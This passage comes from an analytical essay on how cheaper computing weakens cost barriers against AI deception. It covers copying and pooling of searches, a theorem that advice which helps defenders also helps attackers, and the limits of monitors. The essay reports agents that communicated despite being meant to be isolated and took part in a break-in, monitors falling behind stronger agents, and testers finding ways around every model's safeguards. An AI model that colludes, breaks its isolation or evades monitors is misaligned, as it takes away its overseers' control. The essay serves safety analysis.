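Because the formula contains a logarithm, making the search take a thousand times as much computation only doubles how long this barrier lasts. Errors in estimating C or G also matter less than one might expect. If G is twice as large as the developer thinks, the barrier fails only one halving earlier.

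The formula also assumes that the gain stays the same. If the gain doubles every g months, for instance because people give AI agents control over more money, the barrier lasts

t = log₂(C/G) / (1/h + 1/g)

With hardware prices halving every 30 months and a gain that doubles every 24, the 25 years become 11.

A better search method can remove a barrier much faster than falling prices can. With twenty candidates under the single transferable vote, searching round by round instead of trying every ranking cuts the cost as much as 47 halvings of the price would, which would take well over a century of hardware progress at the rate in the table. No formula based on prices can predict when someone will find such a method.

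Nobody knows C or G for a deception by an AI system well enough to predict when a barrier will fail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

### When the designer can keep up

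Falling prices are much less of a problem if the computation needed for the search grows as 2ⁿ and a designer controls n, as with security parameters in cryptography. Adding one to n then doubles the computation needed and offsets one halving of its price. A designer who does this every h months can keep the search equally expensive indefinitely, and can offset all ten halvings in the example by raising n from, say, 100 to 110.

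If the search takes n² steps instead, the designer has to make the problem 41% larger to offset each halving, and 32 times larger to offset ten halvings. An election or an audit usually can't be enlarged that much.

A problem with 2ⁿ possible answers doesn't always take on the order of 2ⁿ steps to solve, as the greedy method in voting shows. A lock with 30 two-way switches has about a billion settings, which would take decades to try at one a second. But if each switch clicks when it is in the right position, a thief can open the lock within a minute by setting one switch at a time. Anyone who argues that a lie is hard to construct because it must satisfy 30 people has to show that the liar can't adjust it to satisfy them one at a time.

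Exponential numbers can also be misleading because computers reach them so easily, as with the memory limits in repeated games.

### Copying a deception

So far the calculation has compared the cost of the search with the gain to a single agent. But the agent that does the searching may not be the only one that benefits. If N agents can each gain G from the same discovery, and copying it costs almost nothing, the search is worthwhile for them as a group when NG is greater than C. The barrier then lasts

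t = h × log₂(C/(NG))

With C/G = 1,024 and 32 agents, the barrier lasts five halvings instead of ten. With 1,024 agents it already offers no protection, and with a million the search would have been worth doing ten halvings ago.

Among people, this somewhat overstates the danger, because each person would rather leave the search to someone else. Copies of one AI model, however, share the same internal settings, so a deceptive habit that training reinforces is present in every copy without any of them passing it on. A single company or criminal may also control thousands of copies and collect all their gains.

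How much copying helps depends on whether the agent has found a single answer or a general method. A false ballot is useful only in the election it was made for, so a voter who copies it into another election will probably gain nothing, but a program that finds false ballots works in any election under the same rule. Designers can make answers useless to others by giving every participant a different problem, as cryptographers do by generating a new key for each user. Different problems do not help against a general method, which attackers can apply to each one.

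### Pooling work

Agents can also divide a search among themselves. This doesn't reduce the total computation, so it doesn't help if price is the only barrier, unless the agents also share the gain. But it does weaken a limit on what each agent can do. If each agent can test a billion possibilities before a deadline, a thousand agents can test a trillion, which is about the same increase as a fixed budget would allow if the price of computation halved ten times.

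Testing one agent alone gives little evidence of what a thousand could do together. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a security evaluation in July, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic became less confident in one part of its safety case after this incident.

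Cooperation also creates more chances to get caught. If each participant has a 0.5% chance of leaving a trace that reveals the plan, a lone agent will almost certainly go unnoticed, but a group of 700 has a 97% chance of being exposed. This assumes that the traces are independent and that someone is looking for them. In this respect, a deception that takes many agents is less dangerous than their combined computing power suggests.

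### Advice from a stronger system

A weak agent may not need to search if it can ask a stronger one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, it is impossible to build a strong system that would prevent this by helping only people with good intentions.

Their model has a defender and an attacker, who play a single round of a zero-sum game. Both know the payoffs, but the game is so large that they may be unable to work out their best strategies. An AI system with unlimited computing power gives advice. It cannot tell who is asking, so its advice and everything needed to understand it are available to both players. The theorem is that the following three statements cannot all be true:

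- In every game, the advice is good enough for the defender to calculate her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice is not good enough for the attacker to calculate his.
- Both players get the same advice.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations and other problems of similar difficulty. It covers generic games, which are games without certain coincidences among the payoffs. Almost every game is generic, because tiny random changes to the payoffs remove the coincidences.

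The attacker can use the defender's advice in three steps:

1. He calculates her best strategy from the advice, just as she does.
2. He notes which moves she uses, and which of his own moves do best against that strategy. In a generic game, the two lists have the same length.
3. He finds the probabilities for his moves that leave her with no reason to prefer one of her moves to another. This only requires solving a system of linear equations, and the solution is his best strategy.

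Suppose a guard can protect only one of two warehouses. If a thief gets into the first, the guard's employer loses 1, and if he gets into the second, the employer loses 3. The guard does best to protect the first warehouse a quarter of the time and the second three-quarters of the time. The expected loss is then 0.75 wherever the thief goes.

If the thief learns this strategy, he can work out his own. Let q be the probability that he goes to the first warehouse. The employer expects to lose 3(1 − q) if the guard is at the first warehouse and q if the guard is at the second. Setting these equal gives q = 0.75. A game with two warehouses is easy to solve without this help, but with thousands of possible moves, the hard part is knowing which ones to use, and the advice to the defender reveals them.

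The guard's strategy limits the expected loss to 0.75 even if the thief has read the same advice, so the theorem doesn't imply that public advice leaves the defender worse off than no advice. The defender does lose the chance to exploit an attacker who doesn't know his own best strategy.

The theorem matters only if the attacker needs the advice. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that working out a best strategy from scratch takes many sequential steps, whereas many processors working in parallel can solve linear equations very quickly. If this belief is false, the attacker could do without the advice.

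Mattsson and colleagues also give a version based on the Partition problem. A defender divides guards of various strengths between two targets, L and R. The attacker, whose strength is exactly half the guards' total, picks one target, and the stronger side there wins. A coin flip decides a tie at L, and the defender wins a tie at R. If the guards can be split into two equally strong groups, as with strengths 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the attacker should attack L two-thirds of the time. If they can't, as with 3, 3, 3 and 5, he should attack L half the time. With many guards, he may be unable to work out which case he is in, but he will learn it from any advice that gives the defender her best strategy.

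An inability argument therefore can't rely on an agent's own limits if the agent can consult a system without them. A small model that could never plan an elaborate fraud by itself might get the plan from a larger one by asking how to prevent such a fraud.

Developers can avoid the result by removing one of its conditions. They can restrict a powerful model to users they have vetted, or have it ask questions that a defender could answer more easily than an attacker. But an attacker can pretend to be a defender, and Mattsson and colleagues observe that he has a reason to do so whenever the advice is worth more than the cost of pretending. This is the same inequality as before, and the cost of pretending convincingly also falls as computing gets cheaper.

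Developers can also accept imperfect advice. The theorem rules out helping the defender fully in every game without helping the attacker fully in every game, but it does not cover how much partial advice would help each of them. Partial advice can be quite favourable to the defender when the players lack information rather than computing power. One of Mattsson and colleagues' examples has four equally likely situations, two in which only the defender's choice matters and two in which only the attacker's does. If the AI system always announces the situation, each side wins half the time. If it announces only the two situations in which the defender's choice matters, she wins three-quarters of the time.

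### Checkers get faster too

Cheaper computing also helps whoever is looking for deception. Suppose a lie gains an agent $1,000 if nobody checks it and costs the agent $4,000 if somebody does. The lie is profitable on average only if the chance of a check is below 20%. A supervisor who can afford to check 5% of the agent's statements today will be able to check 20% on the same budget after the price of computing halves twice. If the agent's search for the lie now costs 1,024 times the $1,000 gain, the price must halve ten times before the search costs no more than the gain, which is eight halvings after the supervisor's checks have made the lie unprofitable.

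This holds only if a check can expose the lie, which it can't when nobody can find the flaw in an argument. It also assumes that the amount of work to be checked does not grow. If the agent makes four times as many statements after two halvings, the supervisor can still check only 5% of them. Cheaper computing also does not lower the cost of a check that takes an hour of a person's time.

More computing power helps checkers most when honest work grows much more slowly than cheating as the problem gets larger. Suppose honest participants need n² steps and a cheat needs 2ⁿ, and computing power increases 1,024-fold for everyone. A designer who started with n = 100 can raise it to 3,200 without making honest participants wait any longer. The cheat would take longer than before if n rose above 110. So in a well-designed system, more computing power for everyone makes cheating harder.

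Monitoring an AI agent has no such built-in advantage. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model performed an assigned task and an unassigned one, while another model tried to detect the unassigned task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a developer that improves its agents must also improve its monitors. The developer may also be unable to use its strongest model as the monitor if it doubts that model's honesty.

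Safeguards against misuse have improved considerably. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, though they still found a way around every system's safeguards. The price of the testers' work would have to halve just over five times to offset that increase. If AI systems could do the work, and its price fell at the median rate in the table, getting around the later safeguards would cost the same as getting around the earlier ones within a year.

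That figure concerns users who try to misuse a model, and the evidence on catching models that misbehave on their own is less encouraging. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but has seen no sign that people's declining ability to monitor AI systems will recover by itself.
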